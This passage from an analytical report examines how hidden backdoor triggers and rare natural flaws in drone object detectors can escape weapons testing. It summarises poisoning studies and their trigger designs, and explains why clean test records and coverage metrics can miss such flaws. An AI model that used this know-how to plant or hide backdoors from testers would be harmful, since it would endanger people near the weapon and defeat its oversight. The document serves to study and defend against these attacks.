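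It also matters how much access the attacker has. Ma and colleagues found that poisoned training images alone barely worked on Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The shirt hid its wearer in only 14 per cent of frames on average. When they controlled the training as well, the average rose to 94 per cent. For that design, a dishonest contractor who trains the model is a bigger worry than a dishonest supplier of pictures. (A model can also inherit a backdoor from a pretrained model that its developers started from.)

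### Triggers tied to class, place and colour

TrojAI's evaluation team built models with known backdoors so that other teams could try to find them. Many of the image triggers were coloured polygons on traffic signs, and Reese and colleagues sort the triggers by the conditions they needed to work. A global trigger made the model assign any sign that carried it to one chosen class. A class-conditional trigger worked only on signs of one class. Some triggers worked only in one place, such as the lower left of the sign, and some only in one colour. Others were a tint over the whole image, such as sepia. A single model could have up to four triggers with different effects.

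These conditions multiply the number of combinations to test. Suppose a painted polygon triggers the failure only on one of 20 classes of vehicle, in one quarter of the roof and in one of six colours. A tester who suspects polygons and paints one at random has one chance in 480 of seeing the failure. The other 479 combinations produce correct outputs, which would look like good evidence that polygons are harmless.

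In object detectors, the triggers could delete a bounding box, add one where there was no object, move one, or change its label. In one of TrojAI's pictures, the model detects every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger patch. On the truck-hunting drone, a moved box could place a truck on the wrong side of the mission's boundary, while the other effects are the familiar misses, false detections and wrong labels. Triggers can also be in the background, like the one TrojAI put in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. A background trigger can affect every object of a class at once, so it may be far from the errors it causes.

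Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, went further and made detection fail across the whole scene. One version of their backdoor hid most of the objects in view. The other flooded the output with false boxes, which took so long to sort through that YOLOv5 needed 114 milliseconds per image instead of 5 on a fast graphics card. A camera that takes 30 frames a second delivers a new one every 33 milliseconds, so the software would soon fall behind.

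The high success rates reported in this literature can be misleading, however. Dunnett and colleagues point out that an object detector can draw two boxes around one object, and that earlier studies counted an attack as successful if the wrong label appeared, even if the correct one was still there. When they repeated an attack called BadDet on three models, the wrong label appeared on more than 99 per cent of objects with the trigger, but the correct label also remained on 45 to 76 per cent of them. If a weapon's detector labels a vehicle both "tank" and "ambulance", the weapon's response depends on the rest of its software. Dunnett and colleagues' own version of the attack reduced the share of objects that kept the correct label to about 3 per cent or less.

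### Conflicting evidence on angle

Ma and colleagues filmed 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, in corridors, a canteen, a car park entrance and outdoors, with people up to 10 metres away. In most videos the shirt hid its wearer from object detectors in all or nearly all frames, including 97 to 99.7 per cent of frames in an outdoor video where the wearer turned up to 90 degrees from the camera. In an indoor video where the wearer turned all the way round, the rates were 83, 97 and 100 per cent for three detectors.

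Zhang and colleagues got a very different result. They pointed a camera at printed patterns and at a real basketball from five positions along an arc from 15 to 165 degrees, and recorded 100 frames at each position. These are the percentages of frames in which the trigger worked:

| Trigger | One edge of the arc | Between | Middle | Between | Other edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat | 15 | 64 | 93 | 62 | 15 |
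| Chessboard | 17 | 67 | 93 | 66 | 15 |
| Picture of a basketball | 15 | 55 | 95 | 60 | 14 |
| Random pattern | 5 | 18 | 88 | 17 | 6 |
| Real basketball | 58 | 85 | 92 | 86 | 60 |

Distance mattered even more. As the camera moved from 1 to 5 metres away, every printed pattern stopped working, while the real ball still worked in 40 per cent of frames at 5 metres.

Part of the conflict probably comes from what the two teams counted. In one of Ma's videos, the camera swings from behind the wearer round to the front, and the success rates are between 99.8 and 100 per cent. Ma and colleagues also write that the models found the wearer normally in that video whenever the bear was hidden. Both statements can be true only if the rates leave out frames in which the camera could not see the bear. In another video, where three people walked away from the camera, the shirt hid its wearer in under 1 per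 cent of frames, and the team marked the result "not applicable". The near-100 per cent figures therefore measure how often the trigger works once it is visible, but a drone's operator would also want to know how often it is visible.

The rest of the difference lies in the triggers and how the models learned them. Ma's models learned from film of real people moving about in the shirt. Their first version of the backdoor in YOLOv3 worked in 86 per cent of frames on average, and the figure rose to 98 per cent after they added examples in poor light and at long range. Zhang's printed patterns looked identical in every training image, whereas the model that responded to the real ball had learned from varied pictures of one. (A basketball also looks much the same from every side, which a flat pattern does not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the shape.)

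A third study supports this explanation. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained an object detector with a trigger that was always in the top left corner of the image. When they tried the same trigger in 144 positions across the image, it worked only about 4 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded in up to 87 per cent of cases at the size used in training, and less often at any other size. A model trained with more varied examples was far less sensitive to position and size. How narrow a trigger is therefore depends largely on how much effort went into it, and testers cannot assume that a planted trigger will be narrow.

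None of these experiments used a drone 200 metres from a truck. People and basketballs a few metres from a camera fill much more of the frame than a truck does at 200 metres, and the steep drop in effectiveness with distance suggests that small markings would work less well at that range.

In all of these studies, researchers planted the backdoor in their own model. The studies show that this is possible, but they do not document a planted backdoor in a fielded weapon. A lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that fielded weapons have none, because a working backdoor does not lower test scores, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

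### Are narrow triggers too fragile to matter?

Even if all these results hold, a trigger that fails when the camera moves may be of limited use to an attacker. The truck-hunting drone's tracker needs only three matches in five frames to confirm a target. Suppose a trigger hides the truck in 15 per cent of frames from one side and 93 per cent from the middle, much like Zhang's chessboard, and suppose the frames are independent. The tracker would still confirm the truck 97 per cent of the time from the side but only 0.3 per cent of the time from the middle, so the driver's safety would depend on the drone's direction of approach.

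A narrower cone helps the attacker only if the drone views trucks from a different mix of directions in combat than in tests, as when testers approach at 20 degrees and combat units at 45. If the mix is the same, a cone with a tenth of the area is a tenth as likely both to show up in a test and to work when the attacker needs it. An attacker can learn about combat approaches by watching them, but testers can remove most of the attacker's advantage by flying the same approaches.

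Angle is rarely the main reason a test would miss a planted trigger, though. The trucks at the test range do not carry the marking, so no number of flights past them would reveal the trigger, even if it worked from every direction. The sceptic may be right that a competent attacker would avoid a 2-degree cone, but the same tests would also miss a broader trigger, which would work more often in the field.

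Some attackers could also accept a low success rate. Painting a marking costs little, and a convoy commander loses nothing by trying one that works on a tenth of approaches. An attacker is much less likely to take the risk of corrupting a weapon's training for such a small return.

The objection does not apply to accidental shortcuts, which, unlike planted triggers, don't have to work often enough to be worth an attacker's trouble. If the running example's condition occurs in 3 looks out of 100,000, a fleet that takes a million looks at trucks will encounter it about 30 times. The narrowest failures in a fielded system are therefore more likely to be natural vulnerabilities than sabotage.

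### Whether behaviour can reveal intent

In each round of TrojAI, teams used backdoor scanners (tools that judge whether a model contains a backdoor) to tell clean models from poisoned ones. Reese and colleagues identified the clean models in the first twelve rounds that at least half the teams had misjudged, using each team's best entry. These made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in nine rounds and 1 to 3 per cent in the other three, for a total of 126 out of 1,730.

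The team calls them candidates for natural vulnerabilities, but nobody has shown that any particular one contains a real flaw. The scanners may instead have had trouble with certain kinds of model. Many candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to fool. Some were text models, and in one round half of the candidates had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, out of eleven datasets in use.

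In a separate experiment, the evaluators looked for flaws directly by designing patches to fool each of the round 11 traffic-sign models, clean or poisoned. Large patches fooled both kinds easily. With small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted polygons, the evaluators sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. Of the most successful small patches aimed at a class with a planted trigger, 73 per cent produced the label the evaluators had planted. Excluding these rediscovered triggers, clean and poisoned models behaved much alike, and no small patch succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always succeeded.

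Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack. That seems fair for TrojAI's own models, but the programme built its triggers to be reliable. A real attacker might settle for a trigger that works 75 per cent of the time, which would put the backdoor in the same range as the accidental flaws. Round 11 was also a poor place to look for natural vulnerabilities, since only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate.

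Different causes can give a model the same mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, two models might both mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school, one because its training data was unbalanced and the other because someone planted pictures in its training set to cause the error. If the models' outputs agree on every image, testing their outputs cannot distinguish the accidental flaw from the planted one.

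In practice the behaviour can still shift the odds. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it was planted, given the behaviour = prior odds × P(behaviour if planted) / P(behaviour if accidental).

A model is very unlikely to learn by accident to mistake one particular sign for another nearly every time a red polygon is present, so the last ratio is large and the finding points strongly to sabotage. For the football pitch the ratio is close to 1, because biased data produce the same error without sabotage. When an attacker copies a plausible shortcut, the model's behaviour is therefore almost no evidence of intent, and investigators need other evidence, such as records of who supplied the images and who had access to the training.

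Testers can start fixing a flaw before they know its origin, but they need to know the origin to estimate the risk in the meantime. If the flaw is an accident that no opponent has noticed, how often the trigger has appeared so far is a fair guide to how often the drone will fail. If somebody planted the flaw, the trigger may be absent for years and then appear on every truck in a convoy.

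## Why a clean test record does not prove a flaw absent

Suppose a team has tested the truck-hunting drone in 10,000 runs and the drone was right every time. In each run it takes one look at one truck, from a random direction, at a random distance and in random light, and no run affects any other. Few real programmes could run tests this good, but even these could easily miss a failure that occurs only under rare conditions.

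### The chance of never meeting the condition

If a condition occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, a single run misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance that *n* runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small.

The condition in the running example (a view from inside the 2-degree cone, a low sun and close range) has a *p* of about 3 in 100,000, or 3.05 before rounding. The chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is therefore e^(−0.305), or 74 per cent. If the drone has this flaw and no other, about three test campaigns in four will end with a perfect record. Doubling the number of runs only lowers the chance of missing the condition to 54 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once takes

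*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 98,000 runs.

### The rule of three

Testers seldom know which condition to worry about, so they usually ask how high the overall failure rate could be, given that they have seen no failures. If the true rate is *p*, a clean record has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

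For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 0.03 per cent, about ten times the rate of the flaw in the running example. The drone could have nine separate flaws, each as common as that one, and still be within the bound.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of having missed the running example's condition |
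|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 98,000 | 0.003% | 5% |

The rule works well for ordinary faults. If a fault appears in one trial in fifty, 150 runs have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, but that probability depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

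### How ordinary errors hide a rare one

No real object detector gets all 10,000 runs right. Suppose the drone's detector misses 3 per cent of trucks for ordinary reasons such as haze, netting or distance. That makes about 300 misses in 10,000 runs, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 17 in either direction, since √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17. If the rare condition occurs once and hides one more truck, the total rises to 301 and clean accuracy barely changes. The team would need about 130 million runs for the extra misses to add up to two standard deviations, even if it knew the ordinary miss rate exactly. That is more than a thousand times the number needed to meet the condition once.

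Engineers can do better by examining the misses individually. Missing a truck at close range in clear air is odd because neither distance nor haze can explain it. But 300 misses are a lot to study, and if engineers repeat the run from three degrees to one side, the drone will find the truck. They could then easily dismiss the original miss as a glitch.

A rare error is much easier to notice if it is of an unusual type. If the object detector almost never labels a bus "truck", one such case stands out among 300 missed trucks, provided the log records each error's type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered software that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car's plans, and logs that show when it failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that such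 logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

Analysts also have to work out what the right output would have been. If a car's software brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. To judge that, they have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the simulation used. A test team has the same problem when a supervisor calls off a drone's attack early.

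### Independence, updates and an opponent's choice

Neighbouring camera frames are not independent trials, so counting each frame as a test overstates the evidence from a flight. At 30 frames a second, a team could claim 10,000 clean tests after less than six minutes in the air. If every encounter with the running example's condition lasts 21 frames, as when a drone crosses the middle of the cone, the bad frames come in bunches. Their average number in 10,000 frames stays the same, but the chance of missing the condition altogether rises from 74 to about 99 per cent.

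Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with two unknown probabilities. *X* is the chance that any given run fails, and Λ is the chance that a run fails when the previous one did. In a long, steady series, runs of failures start as often as they stop, so a success has a failure after it with probability *X*(1 − Λ)/(1 − *X*). A clean record limits only that probability, to about 3/*n*. For small *X*, the bound on the failure rate itself becomes

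*X* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − Λ)].

If failures last 21 frames on average, 1 − Λ is 1/21, and the bound from 10,000 clean frames is 0.63 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. The team can't estimate Λ from a clean record, because estimating it requires at least one failure.

Counting clean runs also assumes that every run tests the same software. Retraining produces a different model, so strictly the count goes back to zero. A team will want some credit for the earlier runs, which is reasonable if the update's actual effects were small, not just its intended ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of driverless cars, offers a way to give this credit by treating the failure rates before and after a change as two linked unknowns. Partial knowledge of how they are related then allows some of the old evidence to carry over. The same method applies when an unchanged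 vehicle moves to a new environment.

The rule of three also applies only to the distribution the runs came from, so a bound from 10,000 runs with dry trucks does not cover trucks with wet roofs.

Failure rates in testing and use differ most when an opponent knows the trigger and can try to cause it. If half of all missions meet the condition, and each mission counts as one look, the failure rate in use is 50 per cent, about 16,000 times the rate of 0.003 per cent in testing. With a 2-degree cone, this would be hard for an opponent who does not control the drone's flight path, but meeting the condition in even one mission in 100 would make the failure rate about 330 times as high as in testing.

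If a condition that triggers a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of test runs and a fraction *q* of missions, it is *q*/*p* times as common in missions as in tests. An opponent who can cause the condition therefore gains more when it is rarer in tests. More runs of the same kind do not change the ratio, because they measure how often the condition occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. An opponent who can choose any input within the operating envelope needs only one that causes a failure, and random sampling cannot prove that no such input exists.

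### Flight software, failure-free hours and driverless miles

The classic arguments about the limits of testing involve no opponent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, were NASA engineers writing about software whose failure could crash an aircraft. They took a typical requirement of the time, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. A program that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in that time, and if each fails with a constant probability *p*, the mission fails with probability

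1 − (1 − *p*)^360,000.

The requirement limits *p* to at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. The testers would also have to check whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

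Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They extrapolated that trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows so much because testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the ones that seldom cause any. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing increased nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about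 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Testing would also miss most of the flaws in a drone that had 50 separate ones, each as rare as the one in the running example. Ten thousand runs would expose about 13 of them on average. If the engineers fixed all 13 perfectly, everybody involved would probably regard the test campaign as a success, but 37 flaws would remain and the total failure rate would fall only from 0.15 to 0.11 per cent.

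Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an assessor should expect after a period *t*₀ without any failure. They started from a prior (a statement of belief before the test) meant to represent ignorance, in which every failure rate is equally plausible. The chance of going a further time *t* without failure is then

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. By the same reasoning, 10,000 clean runs give only an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean, and a 9 per cent chance for the next 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior of complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked out how strong a prior belief an assessor would need to reach a demanding conclusion. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the software has run for a thousand hours without failure. The assessor would have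 to start with a 46 per cent belief that the software would last a million hours, which the test would raise to 50 per cent.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the classical version of the argument to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This figure again comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate is about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

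The 275 million miles are a minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering it without one. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock think a few million miles could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate. The amount of testing needed depends on how strong a claim the tester wants to make.

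Some weapon failures must be much rarer than others, and showing that they are takes many more clean trials. A buyer may accept a munition that misses one truck in twenty, and 60 clean trials are enough to support that rate. It takes about 300,000 clean looks at buses to show that the drone mistakes a bus for a truck less than once in 100,000 looks. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers accept less protection against the system's own faults in exchange for more protection against the enemy. That may be sensible when the fault is a missed truck, but it is harder to defend when the fault is mistaking a bus for a truck.

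Later writers often said the pair had set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000 or 100,000, on how low a failure probability anyone could claim. In a 2011 retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, they denied ever proposing one and said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They also thought that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the simulator and how the outputs are checked now mattered more.

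### Prior evidence

The usual reply to the mileage figures is that developers already have evidence from design documents, earlier tests and experience with similar products, which Bayesian models combine with the test results. But a full prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify. When tests produce few failures or none, the models' results depend heavily on that detail.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, get round this by asking for only a partial prior. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. With no failures in the test, the number of miles needed for confidence *c* in a bound *p* works out at about

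*n* = ln[ *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (*p* − ε).

For cars, Zhao and colleagues set the bound *p* at the human death rate and the goal ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. In the running example, with a bound of 3 in 100,000 and a goal a hundred times lower, the same formula gives about 25,000 clean runs for the confident assessor and 173,000 for the doubtful one, compared with 100,000 under the rule of three.

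The saving depends on whether the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned parts correct. The truck-hunting drone could have a verified subsystem that stops it attacking outside a permitted area. That would justify strong prior confidence that the drone will attack only inside that area, but not that it can tell a bus from a truck.

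The method also cannot give confidence in a bound lower than ε, no matter how much testing is done, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below ε.

### Smooth behaviour between neighbouring conditions

The calculation for random runs uses each look only as evidence of how often failures occur. It does not account for the fact that similar views usually produce similar outputs. If the drone recognises a truck from the north at an elevation of 30 degrees, it will very probably recognise the same truck from 31 degrees, so a tester can use the result from one view as evidence about nearby views.

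Suppose the object detector's score for a truck never changes by more than *L* per degree of viewing angle. If the score is *s* at a tested view and the confidence threshold is *t*, no view within

(*s* − *t*) / *L* degrees

can fall below the threshold. With a score of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and an *L* of 0.03, a single test settles every view within 10 degrees. It would take at least 66 such tests to cover all the directions above the ground, and somewhat more in practice because the round patches overlap. If *L* is 0.15, each test settles only 2 degrees, and the minimum rises to about 1,640. Either figure is for one distance and one state of the light, but both are far below 98,000.

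Other branches of engineering routinely use tests to draw conclusions about conditions they did not test. For example, engineers can load a structure beyond anything it will meet in use and then trust it under normal loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software does not allow this, because a small change in input can produce a completely different output and there is usually no single quantity, like load, that makes failure more likely as it increases.

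Neural networks are somewhere in between. Their scores usually change continuously with the pixel values, but the change can be steep, and a truck is missed if its score drops even slightly below the threshold. Smoothness is a fair assumption for gradual changes such as thickening haze or increasing distance, but a poor one for glint, which can appear or vanish within half a degree. Testers also cannot measure *L* directly. They can measure how fast the score changes between the views they have tried, but the steepest change may be at views they have not tried.

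### Why a backdoor can defeat both replies

Prior evidence about an honest developer's care and skill is relevant to accidental flaws, but not to sabotage by someone who had access to the training data. Clean tests do not help with sabotage either if the trigger is absent from the test range, because a model with a backdoor is then just as likely to produce a clean record as the same model without one. By Bayes' rule, an assessor who starts with a 1 per cent suspicion of a backdoor should still have a 1 per cent suspicion after ten million clean runs. For an accidental flaw as rare as the one in the running example, 98,000 clean runs would cut a 1 per cent suspicion to about 0.05 per cent.

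An assessor may correctly conclude from a Bayesian calculation that the drone fails fewer than 3 times in 100,000 looks under the test distribution, but the backdoor will still work when the opponent paints the trigger on a truck.

Smoothness fails for a related reason. Testing a plain truck from every angle doesn't show how the model will respond to a truck with the trigger on it, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to that difference. The model's behavior can change very sharply between similar inputs. Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor responded to a blue shirt but not to the same shirt in red, so a test with the red shirt would have missed it.

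Ordinary testing can find a backdoor. If the trigger is a common object that appears in one run in 1,000, then 3,000 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once, though testers must still notice the wrong output among the ordinary ones.

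## What it means for tests to cover the conditions of use

In random test runs, some conditions come up many times and others never do. A test team can instead list the conditions it cares about and test each one. Coverage is the share of listed conditions that the tests include. It therefore depends on the list as much as on the tests, and a team can easily reach 100 per cent coverage of a poor list.

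The conditions of use can be listed as factors, such as weather or distance, each with several levels. The levels of weather might be clear, haze, rain and dust. Compass bearing has no natural levels, so testers divide it into bins, for example 36 bins of 10 degrees each. A combination takes one level from each of several factors, such as haze at long range. A team can count the single levels, pairs or larger combinations that its tests include, and the same tests will score very differently on each count.

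### Designed experiments and t-way testing

In a designed experiment, testers change several factors at once in a balanced pattern, so that every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor. Suppose the sun is low or high, the range is near or far, and the truck's roof is wet or dry. The team flies each of the eight combinations once. To estimate the effect of a low sun, it compares the four low-sun runs with the other four. It can regroup the same eight runs to estimate the effects of range and of a wet roof. The team can also detect interactions, such as whether a low sun matters only at close range, which it could not learn by changing one factor at a time.

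This works well for questions such as how much haze lowers the detection rate. It is less useful for a failure that occurs in a tiny part of the space of conditions, because such a failure barely changes any of the averages.

Combinatorial testing has a different aim, which is to make every combination of *t* factors occur at least once, so that any failure caused by such a combination has a chance to appear. With *t* = 2, testers call it pairwise testing. For the three factors above, four runs are enough:

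- low sun, near, dry roof
- low sun, far, wet roof
- high sun, near, wet roof
- high sun, far, dry roof

The suite includes every pair of levels, such as low sun with a wet roof and near range with a wet roof. But no run combines low sun, near range and a wet roof, so the suite would miss a failure that needs all three. The number of runs avoided by testing only pairs grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 combinations, but six runs can cover all the pairs.

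The case for testing only combinations of a few conditions (a small *t*) comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, compared failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single condition or a pair of conditions triggered roughly 70 to 97 per cent of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure required more than six. If that held for every program, a test suite covering all six-way combinations would be almost as good as an exhaustive one, provided the testers had chosen the right factors and levels.

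The pattern makes sense for ordinary software because programmers write rules such as "if the altitude is below 100 metres and the mode is tracking", and few of these rules combine more than a handful of conditions. An object detector has no such rules, and there is no obvious reason why its errors should depend on six or fewer of the factors that a test team happened to name.

NIST researchers have also applied the method to data for machine learning. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compare two datasets by the combinations that occur in one but not in the other. If *U* is the set of *t*-way combinations in the data from use and *T* is the set in the training data, the missing share is

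|*U* \ *T*| / |*U*|,

where *U* \ *T* means the combinations in *U* that are not in *T*. Suppose a team collected all its images against two backgrounds in two kinds of weather, and the drone will meet five backgrounds in four kinds of weather. The training data then contain 4 of the 20 pairs and lack 80 per cent of them. This is a cheap warning that a model is about to leave familiar ground, and the team can compute it before flying at all. It does need labels for weather and background on every image, though, and it counts a pair that occurs daily the same as one that occurs once in ten years.

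### A complete suite that misses the failure

For the truck-hunting drone, a reasonable team might list seven factors: 36 bins of bearing around the truck, 9 bins of elevation, 5 ranges, 4 light levels, 4 types of weather, 5 backgrounds and 6 vehicle types. These give 777,600 combinations, far too many to test in flight.

A suite for a given *t* needs at least one run for each combination of levels of the *t* factors with the most levels. For pairs, those factors are bearing and elevation, so the suite needs at least 36 × 9 = 324 runs.

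| What the suite includes | Runs needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Every level of every factor | 36 |
| Every pair | 324 |
| Every three-way combination | 1,944 |
| Every four-way combination | 9,720 |
| Every five-way combination | 48,600 |
| Every six-way combination | 194,400 |
| Every combination of all seven | 777,600 |

Covering every pair of levels takes at least 324 runs, and 324 are enough if the team arranges the other five factors carefully. The system then views a truck from a different cell in each run, and the suite includes all 1,633 pairs.

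Now put the running example's failure (2-degree cone, low sun, close range) into this list. Suppose the cone lies wholly inside one cell, centred on an elevation of 15 degrees. On a dome of radius 1, that cell has an area of

(10° in radians) × (sin 20° − sin 10°) = 0.0294,

and the cone has an area of 2π(1 − cos 2°) = 0.0038. A random direction within the cell is therefore inside the cone 13 per cent of the time. The suite has only one run in that cell. If its light and range are as likely to be any level as any other, the chance that this run meets the whole condition is

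0.13 × 1/4 × 1/5 ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65 per cent. The team can truthfully report 100 per cent pairwise coverage, and more than 99 times in 100 it will not have met the failure.

Random testing would have done slightly better, with about a 1 per cent chance that 324 random looks would meet the condition at least once. Bins of equal angle cover more of the dome near the horizon than near the zenith, so this cell takes up 0.47 per cent of the dome but gets only 0.31 per cent of the suite's runs.

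The suite is much better than random testing at finding broader failures. If the drone failed throughout the cell, in any light and at any range, the suite would certainly find the failure, while 324 random tests would have a 22 per cent chance of missing it.

### Wide bins and missing combinations

A bin is useful only if the drone behaves the same way throughout it. Software testers call dividing conditions into such bins equivalence partitioning. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard way to find a small set of tests that can represent a large space of conditions. The paper also mentions boundary value analysis, in which testers concentrate on the edges between bins. Neither method helps if the drone's behavior changes inside a circle 4 degrees wide in the middle of a bin.

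The problem gets worse if the team always flies the midpoint of each bin, which is the easiest point to repeat. If the cone's centre is 3 degrees from the midpoint, the team could fly all 777,600 combinations and miss the failure every time. If the team instead picks a random direction within the bin on each run, the full set includes 120 looks with the right cell, light and range, and the team is almost certain to trigger the failure.

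Narrower bins can guarantee that at least one run falls within a small failure region. About 2,000 well-spaced directions are enough to put at least one inside any 2-degree cone on the dome. Testing each direction at four light levels and five ranges takes 40,000 runs, fewer than half the 98,000 random runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the region. The weather, background and vehicle can vary across the same runs without adding more. But the team has to decide in advance the smallest region it wants to be sure of hitting, and a 1-degree cone would need about four times as many directions.

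The pairwise suite also leaves out most combinations of the four factors that the failure depends on (bearing, elevation, range and light). It includes only 324 of the 6,480, or 5 per cent. A four-way suite includes all of them but needs at least 9,720 runs, 30 times as many. Even then, the 10-degree bins are too wide. Only one or two runs fall in the right combination, each with a 13 per cent chance of being inside the cone, so the chance of meeting the failure rises to about 19 per cent.

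Testers can easily check a bin by flying two different points in it and comparing the results. If the drone finds the truck from one and misses it from the other, either something else changed or the bin is too wide. A few hundred such comparisons would show whether the bins are poor in general, but they would probably not include a flight inside one particular 2-degree cone.

### Factors that nobody listed

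So far we have assumed that the trucks at the test range carry the roof marking. If they don't, neither narrower bins nor a higher *t* will help, because none of the seven factors describes the roof.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, gives the best-known example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect approaching people, and they spent six days training it on marines walking. Then they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight marines to reach it undetected, which all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box as they approached, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

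The story is an official's recollection, not a published test report, so we can't check how well the system detected ordinary walking that day. It still shows how a list of test factors can leave something out. The engineers could have covered every pair of distance, light and group size, and every run would still have shown people walking, because how a person moves was a factor with only one level. The failure wasn't narrow, since three quite different tricks worked.

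Once somebody thinks of a factor, adding it to a pairwise suite requires few extra tests. A factor for the roof with six levels, such as plain, wet, netted and painted, would raise the number of full combinations to almost 4.7 million. The minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair would stay at 324, because bearing and elevation would still have the most levels. Teams that use pairwise testing therefore have little reason to keep the list of factors short. They should ask drivers, mechanics and the people who play the enemy which factors are missing, since engineers tend to list the ones they already know how to control.

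The list will still be incomplete. "Painted" covers a very large number of shapes, colours and positions, and the earlier example of a painted polygon alone had 480 combinations. A six-way test suite can miss a failure that depends on only four factors, well within NIST's limit of six, if one of those factors is missing from the suite.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers have tried to avoid the list altogether by measuring what happens inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *DeepXplore*, is

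(neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test image) / (all neurons).

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. By analogy, images that activate neurons for the first time should exercise behaviour that earlier tests did not.

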